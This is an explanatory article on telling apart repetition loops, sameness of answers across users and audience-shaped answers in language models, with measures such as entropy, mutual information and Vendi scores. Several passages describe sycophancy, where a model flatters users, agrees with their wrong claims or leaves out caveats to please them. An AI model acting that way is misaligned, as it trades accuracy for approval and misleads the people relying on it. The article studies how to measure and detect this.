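# Telling sameness across users apart from repetition and audience-shaped answers in language models

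## What repetition, sameness across users and audience-shaped answers are

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude uses the same model to answer millions of people. A common complaint about these chatbots is that they are repetitive, which can mean three different things.

The request "Write a metaphor about time" could lead to any of the three. In a case of repetition, a model might answer that time is a river that carries us, a river that carries us, a river that carries us, without finishing the sentence. In a case of sameness across users, a thousand people might send the request and nearly all get a competent line comparing time to a river. In a case of audience-shaped answers, the model might have some information about who is asking, and so tell a banker that time is compound interest and rewards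 the shrewd, and a poet that time is a blank page waiting for a gifted hand. Both metaphors flatter the reader, though neither reader asked for flattery.

*Within-response repetition* is the recurrence of words, phrases or steps within a single output beyond what the task calls for. *Sameness across users*, which researchers also call population-level homogeneity, occurs when different users make a similar request and receive nearly the same content or style. An *audience-shaped answer* changes with what the model knows or infers about the user. This can be helpful, as when a good teacher adapts an answer to a student. The harmful form is *sycophancy*, which is agreement, praise or slant that puts the user's wishes ahead of accuracy or fair judgement.

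### What evidence each pattern needs

A reader can identify a loop from a single response, without knowing what other users got. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) includes an example from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The model repeats a sentence about "the aestheticization of art" word for word, four times before the excerpt ends.

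Sameness across users can't be detected from a single answer. The line comparing time to a river may be well written, and its only defect is that everybody else gets it too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that during training a model can narrow to a few answers while its quality scores keep improving, because the scores measure one output at a time and each output is good by that measure. The narrowing is visible only in a collection of outputs, such as the 750 time metaphors that Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gathered for *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 80.5% of which used a river.

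Identifying an audience-shaped answer requires a record of which user got which response. If a model gives every banker a metaphor about money and every poet one about paper, the responses look like healthy variety until the tester sorts them by profession. A difference between one banker's answer and one poet's proves little, because a model can give the same person two different metaphors on two tries. The tester has to send the identical input again in a fresh session, which is called *resampling*, to see how much the answers vary by chance before attributing the difference to the user's profession.

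Even a careful reader of one answer would miss some audience-shaping. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts it as sycophancy when a model leaves out a relevant caveat because raising it would be uncomfortable. A missing caveat is hard to notice without another answer that contains it.

### Why people confuse them

Sameness across users is hard to notice, most simply because each user sees only their own answers. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, give the example of "Elara Voss", a name that models give to invented characters far more often than one would expect, although it appeared in no public record or published text before 2023. A novelist who gets the name once has no reason to suspect that other users get it too. One of the thirteen researchers they interviewed had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts in ChatGPT by hand,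 hundreds of times, to see the rarer behaviour.

Asking again from the same account also doesn't show whether an answer is common to all users or shaped to one. Someone who asks for a metaphor every week and keeps getting rivers may be getting what everyone gets, or the chatbot may remember that they once liked one. Similarly, a chatbot that calls a business plan brilliant might say that about every plan, or only when users sound invested in theirs.

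The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, use "intra-model repetition" for similar responses from one model to separate runs of a request, not for loops. "Mode collapse" is used even more loosely. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from an AI safety company, borrowed the term from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator, to describe a language model's drastic biases toward particular completions. One model it examined had a marked preference for 97 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100. Du and Tanaka-Ishii use the same term for looping and loss of variety inside one text. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) defines it as overfitting on a small set of samples during training, and illustrates it with a recurring story about a lighthouse keeper named Elias. *Language Models are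 Lazy Poets* (2026) proposes "model laziness" instead, because "collapse" suggests a breakdown. From about 1.1 million poems by 16 models, it concludes that models can write novel poems but mostly avoid doing so.

To tell the patterns apart, it works best to define mode collapse narrowly, as a model concentrating its probability on one or a few of the many acceptable answers. Mode collapse is then one of several possible causes of sameness across users. A company can also cause sameness by instructing its chatbot to answer everyone in five bullet points, even if the model has no mode collapse.

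### How a model chooses its next word

At each step, a model scores every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text as input. Because each draw affects the next, a small early bias towards a phrase can reinforce itself, which is roughly how Du and Tanaka-Ishii explain loops.

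A setting called *temperature*, written T, controls how lopsided the draw is. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A small T widens the gaps between scores and a large T narrows them, but the order of the words stays the same. The database company Neo4j gives an example with three candidates for the next word. At T = 1, "spaceman" has a 66.5% chance, "toy" 24.5% and "friend" 9.0%. At T = 0.5, "spaceman" rises to 86.7% and "friend" drops to 1.6%. At T = 2, "spaceman" has a 50.6% chance and "friend" 18.6%.

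Identical requests often get different answers at temperature 0, even though the model always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation mainly to server load. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. A tester who finds that two users got different answers at temperature 0 therefore still has to rule out chance.

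Raising the temperature reduces looping much more than it reduces sameness across users. Du and Tanaka-Ishii found more looping at lower temperatures, and the model developer Cohere tells its customers that if a model repeats itself, its temperature may be set too low. Conjecture tested the effect on sameness by asking text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, "Are bugs real?", a question to which it kept replying that there was no one answer. Little changed at a temperature of 1.4. At 1.9 the text soon became incoherent, but until then it was still heading toward the same reply.

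Users can't change the temperature on some current models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets a non-default temperature, and Real Python, a programming site, notes that other vendors have deprecated the setting too.

### Post-training and user context

The scores come from training. A *base model* has only learned to predict text, from a very large collection of writing. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Next they often train it on pairs of answers ranked by preference, and finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that do well on a test or receive high ratings.

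Post-training usually makes a model more useful but less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers publish a copy from each stage. Averaged over 15 tasks, the two versions that went through all three stages kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity of meaning. Researchers disagree about whether post-training creates the sameness. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that it mostly brings out preferences the base model already had.

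Researchers suspect that post-training also causes sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) recounts that the concept entered AI research as a bias produced by training on human approval, which rewards pleasing answers whether or not they are true. Since post-training may cause both sameness across users and answers shaped to please each user, knowing that a model went through it isn't enough to identify which fault someone is seeing.

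*User context* is everything the model can see about the user, including their name, profile, memory of past chats, earlier turns, writing style and stated views. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes how a single shared model can use this context to serve many people. Software ranks a user's past records by their relevance to the current request and inserts the best matches into the prompt. A banker and a poet therefore use the same model, but it receives different text for each of them. This makes testing convenient, because anyone who can change the text can pose as the banker.

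### Comparing answers by meaning

"Time is a river" and "the hours slip past like a stream" have almost no words in common. To catch that kind of likeness researchers use *sentence embeddings*. A separate model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* then measures how closely two vectors line up:

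cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The usual score for a set of answers is the average similarity over all pairs.

Stories can become more alike even as their wording becomes more varied, so counting distinct words would miss much of the similarity. Karouzos and colleagues gave story-writing prompts to the Olmo 3 base model and to the version post-trained to reason before answering. The post-trained version scored higher for variety of wording (0.80, compared with 0.23 for the base model), but the average cosine distance between its stories, which is one minus their similarity, was lower (0.20, compared with 0.54).

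Much of a high embedding similarity score can come from the topic two answers share. Schaeffer and colleagues report a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that give different ideas in response to the same prompt. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked people whether pairs of answers differed in a way that mattered. Embedding scores matched those judgements fairly well overall, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, but the correlation was only 0.43 on questions with a single correct answer.

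Whether answers are similar also depends on the *feature*, meaning the one measurable property being compared. Reif and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had asked for stories about a boy and his pet. She described getting many plots that were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and asked, "Is that similar?" A single similarity score for the whole text doesn't show that the names are the same while the plots differ.

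### When sameness or variation is right

Repetition within a response is a fault in some tasks and not in others, and the same is true of sameness across users. A song repeats its refrain, and a repair manual may do well to repeat "disconnect the power" before every step that needs it. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types by the kind of difference a user would care about. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so every user should get the same one. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many, so a model that always picks Spain is narrower than it needs to be. Everyone who asks how many divisors 196 has should get nine, though the working may differ. For riddles and stories, people generally want the content itself to vary.

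A single question can call for both sameness and variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and the warnings about dangerous doses should be the same for everyone who asks, but the range of treatments should be wide. Dhingra also separates what is good across users from what is good for a single user. Conversations should differ between people with different needs, but each person expects the model to stay consistent with preferences they have already stated.

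Adapting to the user is often good service. A child who asks why the sky is blue should get a simpler explanation than a physics student, as long as it is still true. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) draws a similar line, treating warmth as harmless in itself but as a fault once it can mislead. By that standard, the banker's metaphor is a mild case. Borrowing from finance was reasonable tailoring, but the compliment to the shrewd was unnecessary.

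Sycophancy is easier to identify when a question has a factual answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim is wrong and the model gives the right answer to a neutral version of the question. A user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 should get the answer 6, just as a user with no opinion would.

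## Three quantities that tell the patterns apart

Three numbers can tell the patterns apart. A *repetition score* measures how much a single response repeats itself. *Total variety* measures how much the answers to one request differ across everyone who sends it, so sameness across users makes it low. *User dependence* is the part of that variety that user context explains, and is high when answers are audience-shaped.

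### Scoring one response for repetition

The simplest repetition score counts short runs of words. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words, and Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, describe a standard measure of variety in text, which divides the number of distinct n-grams by the total number. Subtracting the result from one turns it into a score for repetition:

R = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

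"Time is a river that carries us" contains five three-word runs, all different, so R = 0. If the model gets stuck and writes "a river that carries us" three times, the line contains 15 three-word runs but only 7 distinct ones, and R rises to 0.53. A song's refrain also raises R, so when the score is high, a tester has to check whether the task calls for repetition.

R can't detect the other two patterns. If a thousand users all receive the seven-word version, every one of their answers scores 0.

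### Entropy and mutual information

Total variety and user dependence come from information theory. *Entropy* measures how hard an answer is to predict. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) describes it as average surprise. An answer with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p, measured in bits: 0 bits if the answer was certain, 1 bit if it had even odds, and 4.3 bits if it had a 5% chance. Entropy weights each answer's surprise by how often the answer occurs:

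H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy in bits is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into an *effective number*, the number of equally common answers that would give the observed diversity. It is the exponential of the entropy, or 2 to the power H when the entropy H is in bits. Four equally common metaphors have an entropy of 2 bits and an effective number of 4. If one metaphor makes up almost all the answers, the effective number falls towards 1, even though the other three still appear occasionally. Friedman and Dieng borrow the idea from ecology, where it gives the effective number of species in a population.

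*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. If learning that the user was a banker makes it easier to guess which metaphor a chatbot produced, the user and the answer share information. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines mutual information as the drop in entropy and notes that it is never negative, so on average, finding out who the user was can't make the answer harder to predict.

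### Splitting variety into chance and user dependence

Let X be the request, U the user context, and Y the answer or one feature of it. Take a particular answer y that a user u received to a request x. The surprise for someone who knows only the request is −log₂ p(y|x), where the bar means "given". It splits into two parts:

−log₂ p(y|x) = −log₂ p(y|x,u) + log₂ [p(y|x,u) / p(y|x)]

The equation holds because p(y|x,u) cancels on the right-hand side. The term −log₂ p(y|x,u) is the surprise left over for someone who also knows the user. The term with the fraction shows how much likelier the answer was for this user than for users in general. Averaging everything over requests, users and answers gives

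H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,U) + I(Y;U|X)

Total variety equals chance variety for a fixed user plus user dependence. A tester can estimate total variety by pooling answers given to many users. To estimate chance variety, the tester resamples answers for each user, measures how much they vary, and averages the results over users. User dependence is total variety minus chance variety.

Because neither part can be negative, user dependence can't exceed total variety. If nearly everyone gets a river, the choice of image can't depend much on who is asking. Another feature of the same answers, such as the compliment attached to the river, could still depend on the user.

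Skipping the subtraction can badly overstate the user's influence. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) uses one language model to play a user in free-form conversation with the model under test, and a judge model then assigns a verdict. The verdicts agreed about 73% of the time when different models played the user, and 79.1% of the time across two runs with the same model playing the user. Changing the user therefore accounted for only about six of the 27 percentage points of disagreement, and the other 21 arose by chance.

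Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, use the same identity to study how to make a model's answers more varied. They replace the user in the identity with a "diversity source", which is extra information that differs from one answer to the next. They tested Qwen3-4B on a collection of open-ended questions. When the extra information was a random string, total variety was 0.80 bits per token, and essentially none of it came from the string. When it was a short outline specifying things like tone and perspective, total variety was 2.98 bits per token, and the outline accounted for 1.74 of those bits.

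A user profile is also extra information, so it can fail as the random string did. If the model ignores the profiles, even two very different ones produce no user dependence. Zhang and colleagues also found that answers written to one fixed outline varied less than answers written without an outline, although total variation across outlines was higher. If profiles work like outlines, personalization could make a chatbot's answers more predictable for each user but more varied across users.

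### Three models with two answers

An invented example shows how the quantities can differ. Two groups of users are equally common, and a request has two possible answers, A and B.

| | Group one gets | Group two gets | Total variety | Chance variety | User dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A 95% of the time, otherwise B | A 95% of the time, otherwise B | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |
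| Model 2 | always A | always B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Model 3 | A or B at even odds | A or B at even odds | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

Model 1 shows sameness across users. Its entropy is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.29 bits, so its effective number of answers is 1.22. Knowing the user's group doesn't help predict the answer, so user dependence is zero.

Model 2 shapes its answers to the audience. A and B are equally common across the whole population, so the variety is 1 bit. Anyone who knows the user's group can predict the answer with certainty, so all of that variety is user dependence.

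Model 3 has neither fault. It has the same 1 bit of total variety as Model 2, but all of it is chance.

One person who keeps resampling can hardly tell Model 1 from Model 2. Model 2 always gives A to a user in group one, and Model 1 has a 60% chance of giving that user A ten times in a row. It takes 59 tries before the chance of getting only A from Model 1 falls below 5%. If Model 1 gave everyone A every time, no amount of resampling from one account would distinguish it from Model 2, which gives B to the other half of the population.

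A company with millions of logged answers can't tell Models 2 and 3 apart if the logs don't record who asked, because both models produce a log that is half A and half B. Collecting more answers doesn't help. A diversity score computed only from the answers will be the same for both models, even though Model 2 never shows anyone a second option.

So a test needs both user labels and repeated answers for each user.

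### Extending the idea to free text

Counting how often each answer appears works for verdicts and multiple-choice questions, but not for prose, because two pieces of prose are almost never identical. A thousand poems about time would count as a thousand different answers even if they all described a river. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) describes estimating entropy separately for each fixed prompt as usually infeasible. It instead applies a similarity-based version of entropy to many pairs of prompts and outputs, and finds that models' outputs for a given input vary less than the training data does.

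A tester can get around the problem by recording one feature, such as the main image in each poem, and counting that. The alternative is to let partly similar answers count as partly the same, which is what the *Vendi score* does. Friedman and Dieng start with a table K that holds the similarity of every pair of answers, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers with nothing in common. They divide the table by the number of answers, n, and compute its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are numbers that add up to 1 and behave like the shares of different kinds of answer. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

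Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score of n answers equals 1 if they are all identical and n if they have nothing in common. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s = 0.7, these are 0.85 and 0.15, and the score is 1.53. Since 0.7 is about the median similarity that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, two ideas a reader would call different may count as only about one and a half. The tester chooses the similarity function, so a Vendi score means little unless that function is stated, and scores from different embedding models aren't comparable.

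The Vendi score distinguishes between varied sets better than average pairwise similarity, which changes little once sets are already varied. If a large collection contains two equally common and completely different kinds of answer, the average dissimilarity is 0.5 and the Vendi score is 2. With four kinds, the values are 0.75 and 4, and with eight they are 0.875 and 8.

However, the Vendi score has the same blind spot as the unlabelled logs. It measures how varied the outputs are without regard to what produced the variety. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, address this for prompts. A model that gets many different prompts will produce varied outputs even if it always does the same thing with each one. They therefore build a second similarity table, for the prompts, and multiply the two tables entry by entry, so that a pair counts as similar only if both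 the prompts and the outputs are similar. Writing H for the entropy of a table's eigenvalues after division by n, they define

Conditional-Vendi = exp[H(outputs and prompts together) − H(prompts)]

Information-Vendi = exp[H(outputs) + H(prompts) − H(outputs and prompts together)]

Conditional-Vendi measures the variety that remains once the prompt is known, and Information-Vendi measures the variety connected with the prompts. Their product is the ordinary Vendi score. This is the entropy identity again, with multiplication instead of addition because the scores are exponentials.

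Jalali and colleagues tested the split with an image generator and ten kinds of animal. One set of prompts named the animal ("A fox is rolling in the grass"), and the other left it open ("An animal is rolling in the grass"). The Vendi score rose with the number of kinds of animal in both sets. Conditional-Vendi rose clearly only when the prompts left the animal open, because the variety then came from the model. They also generated 20,000 short stories at each of several temperatures with Llama 2, an older open model. Conditional-Vendi rose from 45.4 at a temperature of 0.4 to 49.6 at 1.3, a gain of about 9%.

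Jalali and colleagues condition on prompts, so using their scores to study users is an adaptation. The tester holds the request fixed and builds the second table from user contexts instead of prompts. In the invented example, with similarity 1 for the same answer or group and 0 otherwise, the adapted scores come out as they should:

| | Vendi | Conditional-Vendi | Information-Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
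| Model 1 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The adaptation gives a misleading result if the tester treats every user as completely unlike every other and collects only one answer from each. Multiplying the tables then sets every similarity between different users' answers to zero, so Conditional-Vendi equals 1 and the formula assigns all the variety to the users. Even Model 3 would look perfectly audience-shaped. Collecting several answers per user context prevents this, which is another reason to resample.

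A similar difficulty affects *Users-Distinct*, a measure that Wu, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Guiding Variational Response Generator to Exploit Persona* to check whether a chatbot gives different users different replies. They pooled one reply per user to the same message and computed the share of distinct words and of distinct two-word runs. They tested the measure on chatbots trained on conversations from Douban, a Chinese social network. The Speaker Model, which received a learned representation of each user, scored 0.183 for words and 0.199 for two-word runs. Another chatbot, which had no information about users but drew a random vector for each reply, scored 0.367 and 0.467.

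Wu and colleagues attribute the higher scores of such models to randomness. Users-Distinct measures total variety, so a chatbot can score well by being unpredictable. Their comparison between two versions of the random design is more useful. The version with user information scored 0.377 and 0.486, only slightly above the version without it, and they concluded that the first version made poor use of the information. A tester with only one model could make a similar comparison by also computing the score on the same number of replies to a single user.

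### What the numbers depend on

User dependence is always the dependence of some feature on some set of users, and changing either can change the result a great deal.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how the feature a tester records affects what the test detects. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained what GDP measures to a user whose profile described a retired police officer. It defined GDP correctly, then compared it to the way crime statistics measure a city's safety. A tester would detect the profile's influence by recording the analogy, but not by recording only whether the definition was correct.

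*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* gives the general rule that processing can't increase entropy or mutual information. Reducing an answer to a feature, such as its theme, can therefore remove user dependence but can't create it. The *share* of variety that depends on the user can still go up. Suppose the user's profile determines whether a metaphor is about money or paper, which contributes 1 bit of variety, and random differences in wording add 3 bits. User dependence is then 25% of the variety in the full text and 100% of the variety in the theme. Both figures are correct, so the feature needs to be stated with the percentage.

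The sample of users matters just as much. If 95% of the users in a test come from group one, Model 2 gives A 95% of the time overall and its total variety drops to 0.29 bits, the same as Model 1's, even though it still gives every member of group two a different answer from group one. If a model responds to age but the tester has sorted users only by profession, the differences due to age look like chance. With two groups, user dependence can never exceed 1 bit, however finely the model distinguishes between individuals.

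Wording is a harder problem because real users rarely phrase a request identically. Writing style is part of user context, but any sentence also has accidental features unrelated to the person. Priest (2026) tried to separate the two in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, using consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two language models each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles combining different ages, places, education levels and social positions, and were told to keep every fact. A decision model called Jev then estimated the probability that each complaint deserved money.

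Priest split variance rather than entropy, but used the same logic. Persona effects that appeared in both models' rewrites explained only about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a single complaint. The choice of rewriting model explained 47%, and the order of the answer options and random noise explained 12%. Another 39% came from particular combinations of complaint, persona and rewriting model. Priest interprets this as mostly paraphrase, though the design can't rule out persona effects that appear in only one model's rewrites.

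With rewrites from only one model, Priest couldn't have separated that 39% from the 1.6%, and an accident of phrasing would have looked like a response to the writer's age or education. Sending the identical request under different profiles avoids the problem. A test that has to vary writing style needs several independent versions of each style.

Even a clean measurement of user dependence doesn't show that a model is sycophantic. Model 2's 1 bit could come from useful tailoring, such as giving children simpler explanations, or from sycophancy, such as telling optimists that their business plans are sound and pessimists that theirs are hopeless, regardless of what the plans contain. Mutual information is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on what the answers mean.

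To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to know what a good answer would have been. *From Preference Data to Personalization* labels whether each user's claim is valid and counts agreement as a failure only when the claim called for correction. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. That increase is evidence of sycophancy, but a measure in bits of how much answers depend on the user is not, because it doesn't distinguish appropriate from inappropriate agreement. Low user dependence doesn't rule out sycophancy either, since a chatbot that calls every business plan brilliant gives answers that don't depend on the user.

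## Checking for repetition inside one response

Repetition inside a response is the pattern to check first, because the tester needs only one response. Finding looping answers early also keeps them from distorting later comparisons. If one user's list of constellations keeps repeating Volans and another's keeps repeating Virgo, a similarity score will register the difference as variety.

### Four measures

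Researchers usually call R, the repetition score from the previous section, the *repeated n-gram rate*. Many report *distinct-n* instead, which is 1 − R for runs of n words.

The *compression ratio* relies on an ordinary file compressor, which saves space by replacing any stretch of text that has occurred before with a short instruction to copy it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, define it as

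compression ratio = compressed size / original size

A low ratio therefore means a repetitive text. Some researchers divide the other way round, which reverses the meaning.

*Coverage* measures how much of a text a single phrase takes up. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, find the phrase of N tokens that fills the most space and compute

coverage = N × (occurrences of the phrase) / (tokens in the text)

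The *coverage-based repetition rate* (CREP) is the percentage of responses in which one phrase makes up most of the text, meaning that its coverage reaches a fixed threshold.

The line "Time is a river that carries us" shows how the measures behave when its last five words occur once, three times or 100 times. With three copies, the line has 81 characters, counting commas and spaces. A compressor could store the first 33 characters and add one instruction to copy the rest. If that instruction takes as much space as three characters, the ratio of compressed to original length is 36/81, or about 0.44.

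| | Once | Three times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-3 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Repeated 3-gram rate (R) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Compression ratio | 1 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Coverage by a five-word phrase | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

In a seven-word text, coverage is already 0.71 when nothing repeats, because any five-word phrase covers five of the seven words. Coverage is useful only on longer texts. Lee and colleagues measure it on continuations of 200 tokens, where a five-token phrase that occurs once has a coverage of 0.025.

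R has the opposite weakness. It rises gradually as any text gets longer, since even good prose reuses phrases like "one of the". Researchers who want a yes-or-no answer therefore add conditions. Xu and colleagues count a response as a loop only if it has few distinct tokens for its length, compresses unusually well and runs to at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed.

### Tight loops, soft loops and circular reasoning

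Google's open Gemma 4 models often get stuck repeating themselves when asked for a long factual list. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of repetition. In a *tight loop*, the model repeats a short phrase word for word until it runs out of space. In a *soft loop*, part of the text keeps changing while the content stays the same. When they asked the smallest model, E2B, for the 88 constellations, one list was mostly correct up to number 47 and then gave Volans for the remaining 41.

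The n-gram measures can miss a soft loop completely. In "48 Volans 49 Volans 50 Volans", the changing numbers make every three-word run distinct, so R is 0. Lazaridis and colleagues avoid this problem by removing the list numbers and looking for four identical lines in a row.

Repetition is harder to spot when it takes the form of circular reasoning. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they can return to the same idea in new words. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) grouped the sentences of such working by the model's internal representation of each one. The sequence began to cycle through the same few groups well before any sentence repeated verbatim. A tester can look for this cycling by comparing each sentence's embedding with those of earlier sentences in the same response.

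Duan and colleagues also built 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as computing square roots to many decimal places and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, looped on 62% of them, but on only 6.7% of problems from AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics contest. Most of its loops repeated statements, and the rest repeated digits. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, looped on 4.7% with thinking turned on. Ordinary instruction-tuned models often repeated digits but almost never looped on statements.

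### How a phrase starts to copy itself

A model's *attention heads* are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of these, called *induction heads*, continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan and later says "Michael" again. A head in an earlier layer has already recorded at "Jordan" that the previous word was "Michael". When the model reaches the second "Michael", an induction head uses this record to locate "Jordan" and make it more likely as the next word.

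Copying from context is useful for names, but the same mechanism can copy a whole sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports experiments in which disabling induction heads impaired a small model's ability to learn from its context, though the mechanism is more complicated in large models. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), certain neurons in later layers amplify the copying signal. It also describes a second kind of repetition, in which attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks. That kind appears earlier in training and doesn't need a phrase to copy.

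Each repetition makes the next one more likely. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated sentences up to 200 times in the input of eleven open models and recorded the probability each model assigned to the next repeated token. That probability rose steeply over the first few repetitions. By the end, the median log-odds ranged from 6 (a probability of 99.75%) to 18, depending on the model.

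The chance that a loop continues is the product of the probabilities of each repeated token. If each token has a 99.75% chance of being repeated, a ten-token phrase has about a 98% chance of repeating once more and a 78% chance of repeating ten more times.

During a loop, a model's attention shifts toward the repeated text. Duan and colleagues found that their models attended mainly to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones. Once the recent text consists of repeats, the model has little else to draw on. Memory-saving software can make this worse by discarding earlier tokens that receive little attention. Xu and colleagues point out that during a loop this removes the varied text and keeps the repeats.

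The *sampler*, the software that draws each token, is often the last step in trapping a model in a loop. A common setting, *top-p*, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9 and the repeated token alone has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only candidate left. When this happens at every position in the repeated phrase, the loop is locked and the model can't leave it. In Chen and Wang's test, between 71% and 100% of phrases stayed locked through the last ten repetitions under top-p 0.9, depending on the model. None did when the sampler could draw any token.

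A loop can use up the whole response even when the sampler discards no tokens. At a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped to the length limit in 59 of 360 structured outputs with its usual sampler, and in 53 with no tokens discarded.

### The importance of the first two tokens

Small changes at the start of a loop can prevent it. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 texts and, in each one that looped, found where the dominant phrase began to recur. They replaced only the first two tokens there, choosing from the model's top two candidates, and then let the model continue.

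| | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|
| Always taking the likeliest token | 26.6% | 10.8% |
| Sampling with top-p 0.9 | 5.9% | 0.7% |

The first row is clearer evidence because a model that always takes the most likely token would have produced the same loop again without the change. Some sampled loops would have broken on a second try anyway.

Lee and colleagues separate the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it:

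P(degenerate text) ≤ (chance of entering) × (chance of staying per step)^(steps needed)

The chance of staying in a loop at each step matters most because it is raised to the power of the number of steps. If a text must spend 50 steps in a loop to count as degenerate, cutting that chance from 99% to 95% reduces the probability of staying for all 50 steps from 0.61 to 0.08.

They mainly studied pruning, which shrinks a model by removing some of its parts. Pruning raised the loop rate from 26.6% to about 63% when the model always chose the most likely token. They suggest that pruning removes some of the plausible alternatives that would have led the model out of the loop.

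### Why reasoning models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested open reasoning models on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures and counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. The small model also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

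A model that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop about as often as the teacher, so the researchers concluded that imperfect learning is a key cause. To see how it might cause loops, they trained small models on an artificial maze with a start, a junction and five paths. In the training examples, the walker moved towards the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. Returning is easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the junction is hard. A model that can't tell the five paths apart spreads the 70% evenly and gives each path 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most likely move, so a model that always takes the most likely move keeps going back and forth between the start and the junction. The trained model behaved similarly at temperature 0 and reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, while guessing a path would have succeeded 20% of the time.

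In a second version, the paths in the examples were chosen at random, so there was no right path to learn. The model still developed slight preferences, which persisted from one visit to the next. At temperature 0, it took its most-visited path an average of 11.8 times and reached the goal in 44% of runs. At higher temperatures, it reached the goal in about 99%.

Loops in the training data can add to the problem. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the model behaved normally at first, but once it had repeated something a few times, its probability of repeating it again rose towards 1. Real training data also contain repetitive text, and *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes looping as a possible by-product of learning to predict that text.

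Raising the temperature broke most of these loops without correcting what the model had learned. When the examples for the first maze also explored wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

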